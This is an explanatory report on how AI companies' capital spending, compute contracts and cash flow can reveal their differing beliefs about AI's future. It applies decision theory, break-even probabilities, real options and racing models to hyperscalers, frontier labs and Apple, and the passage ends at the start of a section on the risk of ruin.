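# What AI Companies' Rival Bets Show About Disagreement Over Where AI Is Heading

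## The companies, their spending and the questions on which they differ

Between 2022 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) became one of the largest investment programmes in the American economy. Five companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Oracle. Together they spent $155 billion on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets in 2022, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Forecasts made in the spring put the 2026 total at about $755 billion, most of it for data centres and the chips inside them.

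Each of these commitments is a bet that pays off only in some futures, and the companies have made different bets. They disagree about how AI will keep improving, what people will pay for it to do and how much its makers should give up for safety, and some of their plans can succeed only if others fail.

### Who places the bets

The five companies are *hyperscalers*, the industry's word for owners of very large data centres. Four of them sell cloud computing, which means they rent out much of their capacity to other businesses. The fifth, Meta, earns its money mainly from advertising and wants the capacity largely for its own products.

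*Frontier labs* train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power on a huge scale, which makes them major customers of the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers also own stakes in both labs, so they are betting partly on their own customers. Microsoft holds a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon holds one in Anthropic. Amazon (2026) reported that gains on its stake added $9.5 billion to pre-tax profit in one quarter of 2025.

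Chip makers sell to nearly every AI company. Nvidia, the largest, designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that most AI models run on. It does well as long as some company keeps building AI, no matter which one. Alphabet and Amazon also design AI chips, and Alphabet has begun to sell complete systems of its chips.

Some young companies think the big labs are taking the wrong approach, or at least not the only viable one. Some of them work on *world models*, which learn to predict how an environment changes, often from video or sensor data. Venture capital funds finance these companies. A fund buys stakes in many small firms and expects most to disappoint, as long as one or two earn enough to cover the losses. The hyperscalers can draw on profits from their older businesses and, lately, on the bond and stock markets.

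### Capex, compute, cash and valuation

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, though how many years depends on the asset. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65 percent of its recent infrastructure spending had gone on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's quarterly tally of these budgets. Microsoft spends a larger share on short-lived assets. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported that about 75 percent of its capex now goes on assets such as processors, up from half a year earlier. Companies therefore have to recover their spending on chips by the early 2030s, while their spending on buildings is a bet that runs into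 the 2040s.

They may last longer than that. Oracle's managers said on an earnings call in September 2026, summarised by 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, that the company had renewed every GPU contract that expired over the summer or found a new customer, at 20 percent above the old price, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence of demand for old chips during a shortage, but weaker evidence of what they will fetch once it ends.

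*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or rent compute in later years, and the buyer often owes the money even if its own customers never appear. Anthropic, for example, must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 regardless of how much compute it uses, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

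*Free cash flow* is the cash that a business generates from its operations minus its capex. It can fall while profit stays high, because the company pays for a machine up front but accountants spread the cost over the machine's life. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from that quarter's profit.

A company's *valuation* is the price investors put on the whole company. For a listed company, it is the share price times the number of shares, so it changes throughout the trading day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) notes that Alphabet's valuation fell by about $500 billion the day after it published those results. For a private company, people infer the valuation from what the latest investors paid for their stake, possibly months ago.

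### The scale of the spending

The table below is in billions of dollars. The yearly figures and the spring forecast come from Wachter and Wachter. The last three columns show guidance for 2026 (the figure or range a company gives investors in advance), which Fitzgerald collected.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, January guidance | 2026, July guidance | 2026, October guidance |
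|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | – | – |
| All five | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | – | – | – |
| Without Oracle | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

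Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then took off. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6 percent of American GDP in 2022 and 2.4 percent in 2026. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. (The ratio is rough, since the companies also build abroad.)

Companies mostly raised their 2026 spending guidance as the year went on. Alphabet raised its range in steps, from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion by July, well above what analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). Only Microsoft cut its guidance, in October. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed outside suppliers who were late in delivering capacity and said that demand still exceeded supply, so the cut is not evidence that Microsoft had become less willing to spend.

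Oracle's financial year ends in May, so it does not fit the guidance columns. It expects capex of $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, but a net cash outlay of no more than $70 billion. Some of its customers now pay in advance or bring their own hardware, which shifts part of the risk to them.

### How far the figures can be compared

The company filings and earnings releases broadly support these numbers, but the companies do not all count the same things, mainly because they treat leases differently. A finance lease is a rental of a building or machine on terms so close to ownership that accountants treat it as a purchase. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report the cash they pay for property and equipment, Meta adds the principal it repays on finance leases, and Microsoft includes new finance leases in its headline number. Even one company's figure for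 a single year can vary. Amazon's capex for 2025 is $132 billion in the table, but *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives $128 billion. The gap probably arises because Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds of property and equipment sales from capex when it calculates free cash flow.

The 2025 and 2026 figures in Microsoft's row cover different kinds of year. The $65 billion for 2025 is for the financial year that ended in June 2025, whereas the $170 billion of October guidance is for calendar 2026. Microsoft's capex rose 30 percent to $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which implies about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2025, more than half of the "2025" figure. Much of Microsoft's apparent increase therefore comes from the mismatched periods, and the near-doubling of the five-company total from 2025 to 2026 is somewhat overstated.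 Comparing the same quarter in two successive years avoids the problem and still shows very fast growth. On Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year before.

The totals also include some spending on things other than data centres. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots and satellites, and the older figures cover plenty of warehouses and offices. At the same time, the table leaves out smaller owners of data centres such as CoreWeave, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which together added about $38 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from one of these firms, the rent counts as a running cost rather than capex.

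### What the companies have signalled for 2027

So far the companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". When Wachter and Wachter wrote in June 2026, none of the five had given a formal 2027 figure in a regulatory filing, so they used contracts, leases and revenue targets to estimate one of $1,090 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest alone will probably reach $1 trillion. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that analysts forecast $1.2 trillion for a broader measure of technology infrastructure, up from $790 billion in 2026. These estimates cover different sets of companies, but all point to another large increase.

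Contracts are better evidence of spending in 2027 and beyond than the companies' descriptions of their plans. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924.4 billion of future purchase commitments, about four and a half times its planned capex for the year. These cover video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, so not all of the money is for AI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) takes the figure from Alphabet's quarterly filing, which also lists $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started and $98.5 billion of guarantees, under which Alphabet pays if the tenants of other companies' data centres cannot. Other hyperscalers have also signed contracts far in advance. According to Wachter and Wachter's reading of Microsoft's filings, its leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

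Customers have also made commitments to these companies. Alphabet has a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion, meaning work customers have signed for that it has yet to deliver. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release gives an equivalent figure of $677 billion for business customers, and Oracle's backlog is $664 billion. These backlogs make the building look somewhat less speculative. But Alphabet's own commitments exceed its backlog by more than $350 billion, and it will have to cover the difference from its own products, such as search and YouTube, or from customers who have not signed yet. The backlogs also depend on customers being able to pay, and some of those customers are labs that must themselves find the money.

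### Where the cash has gone

The spending has sharply reduced the free cash flow of some of the most profitable companies in history. By Fitzgerald's tally, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after capital spending in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, swung the most, from $14.8 billion a year earlier to minus $42.4 billion over those twelve months, even though cash from operations rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion. Alphabet's fell 73 percent to $19.7 billion over the twelve months and was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. A European fine and a stockpile of chip systems for sale lowered that quarter's figure further than capex alone would have. Even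 so, Alphabet bought back no shares and raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new stock. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter. Oracle's was minus $5.4 billion in the three months to August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

Microsoft is the exception. Its free cash flow is still positive, and Hood expects it to stay that way through the financial year ending in June 2027.

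The source of the money matters when inferring a company's beliefs from its spending. A company that spends spare cash on data centres gives up dividends and share buybacks. One that borrows or sells new shares to build them also has to persuade lenders or investors, and has less room for error if customers arrive later than expected.

### The questions that divide the companies

These plans reflect three disagreements. The first is about whether *scaling*, which means training and running models with more compute and data, will remain the main source of improvement or whether further progress will need new methods. The second is about what work *agents*, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision, will do and who will pay for it. The third is about how much speed, revenue and computing power a company should give up to make its systems less dangerous.

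The companies' budgets may seem to show their answers to these questions. Wachter and Wachter take a similar approach to the industry as a whole, calculating the jump in productivity that would justify its total spending. A company's *revealed forecast* is the belief that would make its actual commitments sensible, while its *stated forecast* is what its leaders say they expect.

Some of the stated forecasts are about ordinary business growth. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defends the $220 billion by predicting that the cloud business will grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Alphabet's October earnings calls. A company that expected superintelligence by 2030 might order the same chips as one that expected only a very good decade for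 cloud computing, so it is unclear whether differences in spending show differences in belief.

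## What an investment can and cannot reveal about a belief

The forecast revealed by an investment is a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and the range depends on what the company wants and what it stands to gain or lose in each possible future. Anyone inferring a probability from the existence of a data centre must therefore first specify those payoffs, which outsiders rarely know.

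A stated forecast doesn't require us to infer a belief from an investment, but executives have reasons to shade their forecasts because investors, recruits and regulators react to them. A target is a result that managers work towards, perhaps without thinking it likely. In practice, one statement can be both a forecast and a target. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel reminded Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. Amodei called this its best attempt at a very uncertain prediction, and added that Anthropic might make a profit as early as 2026. A lab orders its compute a year or two ahead, so by his account it makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. The 2028 date is therefore poor evidence of how capable Amodei expects AI to be in 2028.

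Anthropic's compute purchases fit both a short forecast and a longer one. Amodei's hunch was that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two. Patel objected that Anthropic was buying far too little compute for a company whose leader believed that. He thought its purchases would suit someone who expected AI to generate trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. Amodei rejected this, saying he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030. He said he held back because the company would go bankrupt if it bought for the fastest case and was off by a year.

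### How choices among bets reveal probabilities

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out in 1926 how to measure a belief by the bets a person will accept. He took the strength of a belief to be how far someone would act on it. His method starts with an event that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as the fall of a coin. If she does not mind whether heads wins her a large prize and tails a small one, or the other way round, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The coin can then be used to measure how much she values other things. If she is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday and a coin toss for a car or nothing, she values the holiday halfway between the car and nothing. Once her values are on a scale, the odds she will accept on any other event measure how probable she thinks it is.

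Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the theory its standard form in 1954. He considered a person choosing among acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and set conditions for consistent choice. One condition is that if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the size of the prize does not change her preference. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if she assigned every event a probability and every outcome a value, then picked the act with the highest average value.

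The probabilities inferred from a person's choices are unique only if an outcome has the same value whichever future comes about. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that each probability *p* enters the calculation of average value only multiplied by a value *u*. If *p* is replaced with any other probability *q* and the value in that state is multiplied by *p*/*q*, the product stays the same. The person would then make all the same choices, so observing her choices cannot reveal which pair of probability and value is right.

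An investor's bet on AI depends on how much she expects money to be worth to her in each outcome, as well as how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose she is indifferent between a claim that pays $1 million if transformative AI (AI that changes economic growth or human survival at least as much as an industrial revolution would) arrives by 2035 and a claim that pays $1 million if it does not. If a dollar would be worth the same to her in both futures, she thinks the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 50 percent. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in the AI future, because there would be so much more to buy or invest in, she thinks the chance is one in three. If it would be worth half as much, because everyone would be rich, she thinks the chance is two in three. Nobody knows what a dollar will be worth after transformative AI, and investors may well disagree about it.

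### The break-even probability

For ordinary business decisions it is reasonable to set that problem aside and count in money. Suppose a project costs *C* today, is worth *V* if it succeeds and has a resale value of *R* if it fails, with *V* greater than *C* and *C* greater than *R*. All three are present values, which means that later sums are marked down for delay and risk, and *V* is net of running costs. If *p* is the chance of success, investing makes sense when

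*pV* + (1 − *p*)*R* ≥ *C*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ (*C* − *R*)/(*V* − *R*).

The fraction on the right is the *break-even probability*, the lowest chance of success at which the investment is worth making. It is often easier to think of it as the loss on failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on success.

Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 400 if it succeeds, or 40 in resale value if it fails. It breaks even when the probability of success is 60/360, or 16.7 percent. A rival faces the same cost and resale value but would earn only 200 from success, perhaps because it has no search engine or cloud business in which to use the result. Its break-even probability is 60/160, or 37.5 percent. If both companies put the chance of success at 30 percent, the first expects to get back 148 and invests, while the second expects 88 and stays out. An observer who assumed that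 their payoffs were equal would wrongly conclude that they disagree about the chance of success.

The formula gives only a lower bound on confidence. The first company's decision implies that its managers put the chance of success at 16.7 percent or more, so they could think the project barely worth trying or nearly certain to succeed. Large payoffs greatly lower the bound. A venture fund that pays 100 for a stake that would be worth 10,000 on success and nothing on failure needs only a 1 percent chance of success to break even. Spending $200 billion on a project therefore doesn't show that a company is sure it will succeed, and that inference is weakest for the most ambitious projects, where the potential payoff is largest.

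The bound becomes an estimate if we also assume that a company maximises its value. Companies choose how much to build as well as whether to build, and if each extra dollar earns less than the one before, a value-maximising company will keep spending until the last dollar just breaks even. For that dollar, the inequality becomes an equation. Wachter and Wachter take this step, assuming that firms maximise value and that the marginal investment has a net present value of zero. They call this conservative, since a firm that expected to do better than break even on its last dollar would have to be more optimistic still. But the estimate requires knowing the payoff on the last dollar, which is harder to find out than the payoff on the whole project, and trusting that managers are in fact maximising the firm's value.

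### Why one decision is never enough

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an illustration from a laboratory game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people like fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two aims (maximise your own share, or care equally about both players) with three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept offers of various sizes. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including two that care only about their own share but expect low offers to be refused.

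Economists usually get round this problem by assuming that people know the true odds, so they only have to infer people's aims. Manski considers this assumption "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because people who form expectations have the same patchy data as the economists who study them. Commentators on AI spending tend to do the reverse, assuming that companies want profit and inferring what odds they believe in. This may be safer, because listed companies do mostly want profit, while nobody has a record of past AI transitions that would show the true odds.

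The assumption that only financial returns matter is less safe for some of the labs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who took this seriously might build a model whose chance of commercial success was too low for an ordinary investor, because they wanted a careful company at the frontier. They might also turn down a project that was certain to make money. In either case, the break-even probability calculated from dollars alone would be wrong, and not even a reliable lower bound.

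Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and use the answers together with their choices. Economists have asked for such probabilities in surveys since the early 1990s, on topics such as job loss and future income. AI executives volunteer dates and hunches, but they seldom give a probability for a defined event and rarely state the payoffs they have in mind. An estimate such as "a 40 percent chance that this site earns back its cost by 2032" would be far more useful than a prediction about superintelligence.

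### Evidence that narrows the range

Several decisions by the same company reveal more about its managers' belief than one does, especially if the company turned something down. For example, it might accept the earlier project, which needed a 16.7 percent chance to break even, and reject a second that depends on the same event. If the second project also costs 100 and has a resale value of 40, but would be worth only 250 on success, its break-even probability is 60/210, or 28.6 percent. Accepting the first and refusing the second puts the managers' belief between 16.7 and 28.6 percent. But companies announce the projects they build, not the ones they reject, and a refusal may only mean that they ran short of money or electricity, or preferred to wait.

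Contract terms matter as much as the announced sum. The table shows the project that costs 100 and would be worth 400 if it succeeded, with different assumptions about what happens if it fails.

| Terms | Gain on success | Loss on failure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assets sell for 40 | 300 | 60 | 16.7% |
| The assets sell for nothing | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| The company can cancel after paying 30 | 300 | 30 | 9.1% |

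A press release could describe each of these as an investment of 100. The company that cannot withdraw has given the strongest evidence of confidence, while the one with an exit clause has so far risked only 30. Anyone who compares announced projects without reading the cancellation terms may therefore rank the companies' confidence in the wrong order.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $475 billion on cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. As with the Microsoft contract, Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much computing it uses. Its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate $475 billion equals more than 14 years of revenue. Managers who sign such contracts must see a serious possibility that revenue will grow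 several times over.

Anthropic's customers have revealed much less about their beliefs. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, so they need only believe that the service is worth its price this month. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of work under contract still to deliver, a small fraction of what it had promised its own suppliers. It is now offering discounts to business customers who commit to minimum payments over several years with no right to cancel. Customers who accept are also forecasting that the service will be worth paying for over those years.

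Even so, $475 billion overstates what Anthropic has staked. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand. If demand collapsed, Anthropic could not pay everything it had promised, and its suppliers would have to absorb the shortfall or find other customers. Shareholders can lose at most the whole value of the company, so Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other suppliers who agreed to rely on Anthropic's future revenue bear part of the risk.

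Decision theorists have found another way to separate belief from payoff. The established view, according to Baccelli, is that choices can identify a belief only when the chooser has some influence over the outcome. (He argues that influence may be enough but is not necessary.) People who pay to make an event more likely show how much they want it. If a lab spends 15 on research that raises its chance of success from 30 to 35 percent, success must be worth at least 300 more to it than failure, since 5 percent of 300 is 15. Knowing that minimum makes the lab's other bets easier to interpret. The method applies in principle to AI labs, which spend a great deal on raising their own chances, but an outsider would need to know how much the research raised them, and the lab itself probably doesn't know. The influence also changes the meaning of *p*, which becomes the chance of success given everything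 the company plans to do rather than a forecast of how AI will develop in general.

### Whose belief it is

Several parties are involved in an investment, though this report has so far treated the company as a single decision-maker. A chief executive proposes a data centre, a board approves it, and lenders and shareholders fund it. Each has different things to gain or lose.

Suppose the owners of the 100 project put in 20 of their own money and borrow 80, promising to repay 90. If the project succeeds, they keep 310 of the 400, a gain of 290. If it fails, the lender takes the 40 from the sale of the assets, and the owners lose their 20. The owners' break-even probability is 20/310, or 6.5 percent. The lender gains 10 on success and loses 40 on failure, so its break-even probability is 40/50, or 80 percent. The two parties therefore need very different minimum levels of confidence to back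 the same building. (Real projects have more than two outcomes, and lenders are repaid in many futures that disappoint the owners, so the lender's 80 percent would refer to a less demanding kind of success.) A loan secured only by the data centre is thus good evidence of what the lender thinks about data centres, but an ordinary Alphabet bond is not, because the lender can also count on profits from search advertising.

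Economists speak of an *agency problem* when the person who decides has different interests from the people whose money is at risk. A chief executive may gain pay and standing from running a larger company. He may also fear being remembered as the man who missed AI more than he fears wasting shareholders' money. These private motives make him willing to invest at a lower chance of success, so an outsider who ignores them will think he is more optimistic about AI than he is.

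Overconfidence is a different distortion, in which the manager's belief is sincere but too optimistic. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied it among the chief executives of large American companies in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005). They needed a sign of confidence separate from the companies' investments, so they looked at what the executives did with their own money. An executive's salary and reputation are already tied to the firm, so he should normally cash in his stock options once they are worth a good deal. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they held their options too long or kept buying more of the company's shares. These executives' investment depended more heavily on how much cash their firms had. The paper's explanation is that they overrate their projects and think the market undervalues their shares, so they overspend when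 they have cash and cut back when they would have to raise money from outside.

The hyperscalers fitted the first half of this pattern while they were paying for data centres out of profits, but the second half fits them less well. Alphabet sold both bonds and new shares in the third quarter of 2026 and did not cut its plans. An executive who thought the company's shares were far too cheap would be reluctant to issue more. This is modest evidence against one type of overconfidence, but not against optimism that executives and investors share.

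What insiders do with their own companies' shares is mainly evidence of sincerity. A founder who refuses to sell probably believes what he says, and the executives Malmendier and Tate studied presumably did too. Sales are harder to interpret, because people also sell to pay tax, buy houses or diversify. Existing holders will sell shares in Anthropic's listing, but the October prospectus leaves the number of shares blank.

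Who controls a company also affects whose forecast is worth comparing with its spending. At Anthropic, a company formed by the seven founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial interest elects a majority of the directors. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's shares carry a claim on profits. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. If so, Amodei's views are a better guide to Anthropic's spending decisions than a hired chief executive's would be at a firm with a strong board. But the new shareholders and the suppliers will bear much of the loss if he is wrong.

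### When two bets are incompatible

Two bets are *incompatible* when no likely future lets both pay off. Here, a bet pays off if it earns back its cost plus the required return by a chosen date. To find out whether two bets are incompatible, we check each likely future in turn. The table shows a company that builds data centres, with the payoffs used above, and a start-up that spends 10 on a new method of making AI and would be worth 200 if the method worked.

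| | Scaling stays the main source of progress | A new method replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre builder | +300 | −60 |
| New-method start-up | −10 | +190 |

Each column shows one gain and one loss, so on these figures the bets are incompatible. But the start-up will itself need data centres to train its models and serve its customers, so the second column combines two different futures. If the new method needs very little compute, the figures hold. If it needs a lot, the builder can rent its data centres to the start-up, or to larger companies that copy the method, and might make 100 while the start-up makes 170. As long as this outcome is reasonably likely, the two bets are compatible, even if the two chief executives flatly contradict each other in public.

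The builder has bet on demand for compute, whichever method creates it. A new method could hurt it only through chips and networks designed around today's models, or through a long contract with a lab that falls behind. If the new method takes ten years to arrive, chips that earn back their cost within six will not have lost the builder money. A frontier lab is more exposed than the builder because its valuation depends on keeping a lead in models, although it could try to copy the start-up or buy it.

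Many rival bets reflect only competition for the same customers. Two labs that sell coding agents may hold identical views about AI and differ only over which has the better product. Both can do well if the market is large enough. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei expected the industry to settle at three or perhaps four profitable firms, as cloud computing has. Rival bets become incompatible when they together require more customers than the market has. If each of two labs needs 60 percent of customers to cover its commitments, they can't both succeed, even if they agree about the technology.

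Other bets help each other. Anthropic's growth fills Amazon's data centres and raises the value of Amazon's stake in it. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the large venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, extends the point to companies with no such ties. It attributes the building boom partly to rivalry among the cloud companies, and calls the result "effectively a subsidy" for start-ups, because the builders bear the risk while competition among them should push prices down. Sequoia backs start-ups, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. It means that a builder who overestimates demand may lose money and make compute cheaper for a start-up trying to prove it wrong.

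People who agree about the future can still make incompatible bets. In the two-column table, the builder breaks even if scaling has a 16.7 percent chance of continuing, and the start-up's backers break even if the new method has a 5 percent chance of winning. An investor who thought the two futures equally likely would make both bets. Incompatible bets prove a disagreement only when their break-even probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, such as 60 and 55, because then no single set of beliefs can justify both. Venture investments will hardly ever meet this test, because they often need only a few percent chance of success. Long contracts without an exit and loans secured on a single data centre come much closer.

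## Why firms with the same forecast place different bets

The break-even probability compares investing now with never investing. But companies can usually invest later instead, and they have to consider what their rivals will do in the meantime and whether they could survive a loss. Two companies that agree about AI can therefore spend very different amounts on it.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a data centre for 100, either this year or next. By next year everyone will know whether demand for AI is strong, which would make the data centre worth 180, or weak, which would make it worth 60. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company discounts next year's money at 10 percent. If it builds now, it pays 100 for a data centre worth 120 on average next year, or 109.1 in today's money, so it expects to gain 9.1. If it waits, it builds only if demand is strong, so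 it has an equal chance of gaining 80 or nothing. That averages 40 next year, or 36.4 in today's money, which is four times the expected gain from building now.

In economics, a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. In their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that a company that builds now gives up this option and should count its loss as part of the cost. This matters when the company can't easily get its money back and will learn something useful by waiting, as is the case with data centres.

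In this example, even a company that was certain of strong demand would wait. Building now would be worth 63.6 and building next year 72.7, because the company would pay later and the example leaves out the year of revenue it would lose in practice. So a company can be sure that AI will succeed and still spend very little on it this year.

Apple would need far fewer data centres than Amazon even if its managers held exactly the same beliefs about AI, because it doesn't rent out computing power. Its annual report shows capex of about $12.7 billion in the year to September 2025, less than a tenth of what Amazon spent in calendar 2025. Joshi (2026), in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business*, calls Apple the market's "control group", notes that investors briefly valued it at $5 trillion for its restraint, and expects either the spenders or the abstainers to be proved wrong. On that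 reading, Apple's restraint is a bet against the others. But a control group should differ from the treated group only in the treatment, and Apple also has a different business.

There is some evidence that Apple plans to buy AI from others. In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of the next generation of Apple's own models. Apple thereby gets the use of a frontier model without paying to develop one. The plan works best if several companies sell models of similar quality, since they will then compete for Apple's business. Joshi quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who thinks "every model is substitutable", and Amazon's Andy Jassy, who predicts at least half a dozen comparably good ones. (Both run clouds that offer models from several labs, so they would like this to be true.)

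A company that doubted AI's prospects might sign the same deal with Google that Apple did, as cheap insurance. Apple's budget therefore shows that its managers see no urgent need to own AI data centres, but it is weak evidence of what they think AI will be able to do. A long contract for models with a large minimum payment would be much better evidence of that.

### Racing

Waiting is worth less if a rival can take the opportunity first. If a rival would take four fifths of the gain from waiting, waiting is worth only 7.3, less than the 9.1 from building now, so the company builds at once. Waiting is the better choice only if the company expects to lose less than three quarters of the gain. Of two companies that both put the chance of strong demand at 50 percent, one that expects to lose 70 percent of the gain by waiting should wait, and one that expects to lose 80 percent should build.

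David Cahn's Sequoia Capital essay on the game theory of capex makes the same point with a thought experiment. Cahn thinks that if you knew for certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet, and you owned the only AI company in the world, you would take your time. You would wait for some revenue, see how the liquid cooling performed, and put new power stations in the right places before building data centres close to fibre-optic cables. He concludes that the argument over capex is about speed rather than size, and that someone can believe in AI and still think the companies are building too fast.

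A strong believer might even have more reason to delay, because rapid progress makes today's data centres obsolete sooner. Cahn reports that industry experts predict nobody will ever train a frontier model in the same data centre twice. So far, obsolescence has cost the builders less than one might fear. Oracle found new takers for its four-year-old chips at higher prices in 2026, since a chip too old to train the best models can still serve customers.

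Cahn says the cloud companies are hurrying because they can't risk letting each other get ahead. Land, power and labour are scarce, so a company that waits may find that its rivals have bought them. The companies also have large cloud businesses to defend. Suppose that staying out of AI would cost a company 20 of its existing business, and that it has to decide now or never. That threat lowers the chance of strong demand it needs to justify building from 41.7 percent to 23.3 percent, because an expected loss of up to 20 from building is better than a certain loss of 20.

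Executives have defended their budgets in similar terms. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that the risk of under-investing was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg went further on the Access podcast in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in spending too little. He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, the company would be out of position for the most important technology.

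Both men had budgets to justify, so their statements should be discounted somewhat. But even taken at their word, they were comparing how bad two mistakes would be, and they gave no probability for either. A manager who thinks that missing superintelligence would be ten times worse than wasting the money should prepare for it even if he thinks it fairly unlikely to arrive on the early date. Meta's capital spending is therefore weak evidence that Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within three years.

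Racing can also make a whole industry spend too much without anyone misjudging the odds. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this problem in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), where the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each company must spend 20 to enter, and all entrants have the same chance of winning. A fifth company will still enter, because a one-in-five chance of 100 just covers its costs. The five companies together then spend 100 to win 100. Each counts its own chance of winning as a gain, but much of that chance comes at the expense of the other four. Society benefits from the fifth entrant only if the discovery comes sooner or becomes more likely. (The result can also go the other way. A winner who captures only a small part of a discovery's benefits has too little reason to look for it.)

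All five companies in this race share the same forecast, which includes four of them losing. How much each one spends depends on the size of the prize and the cost of entry, so the spending does not mean that any of them confidently expects to win.

The prize for being first seems smaller in AI than in a patent race. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a lead that passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic within months, and investors who back several labs because they expect more than one to win. The prize would be larger if an early lead helped a lab get further ahead, as a lab that plans to automate AI research, like Anthropic, might hope. So the strength of the racing argument depends partly on a forecast of how long a lead will last, and companies may well disagree about that.

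### The risk of ruin

Alphabet and Meta could write off an unneeded data centre and still earn money from advertising, but a company with no other business has to consider whether it would survive the loss.

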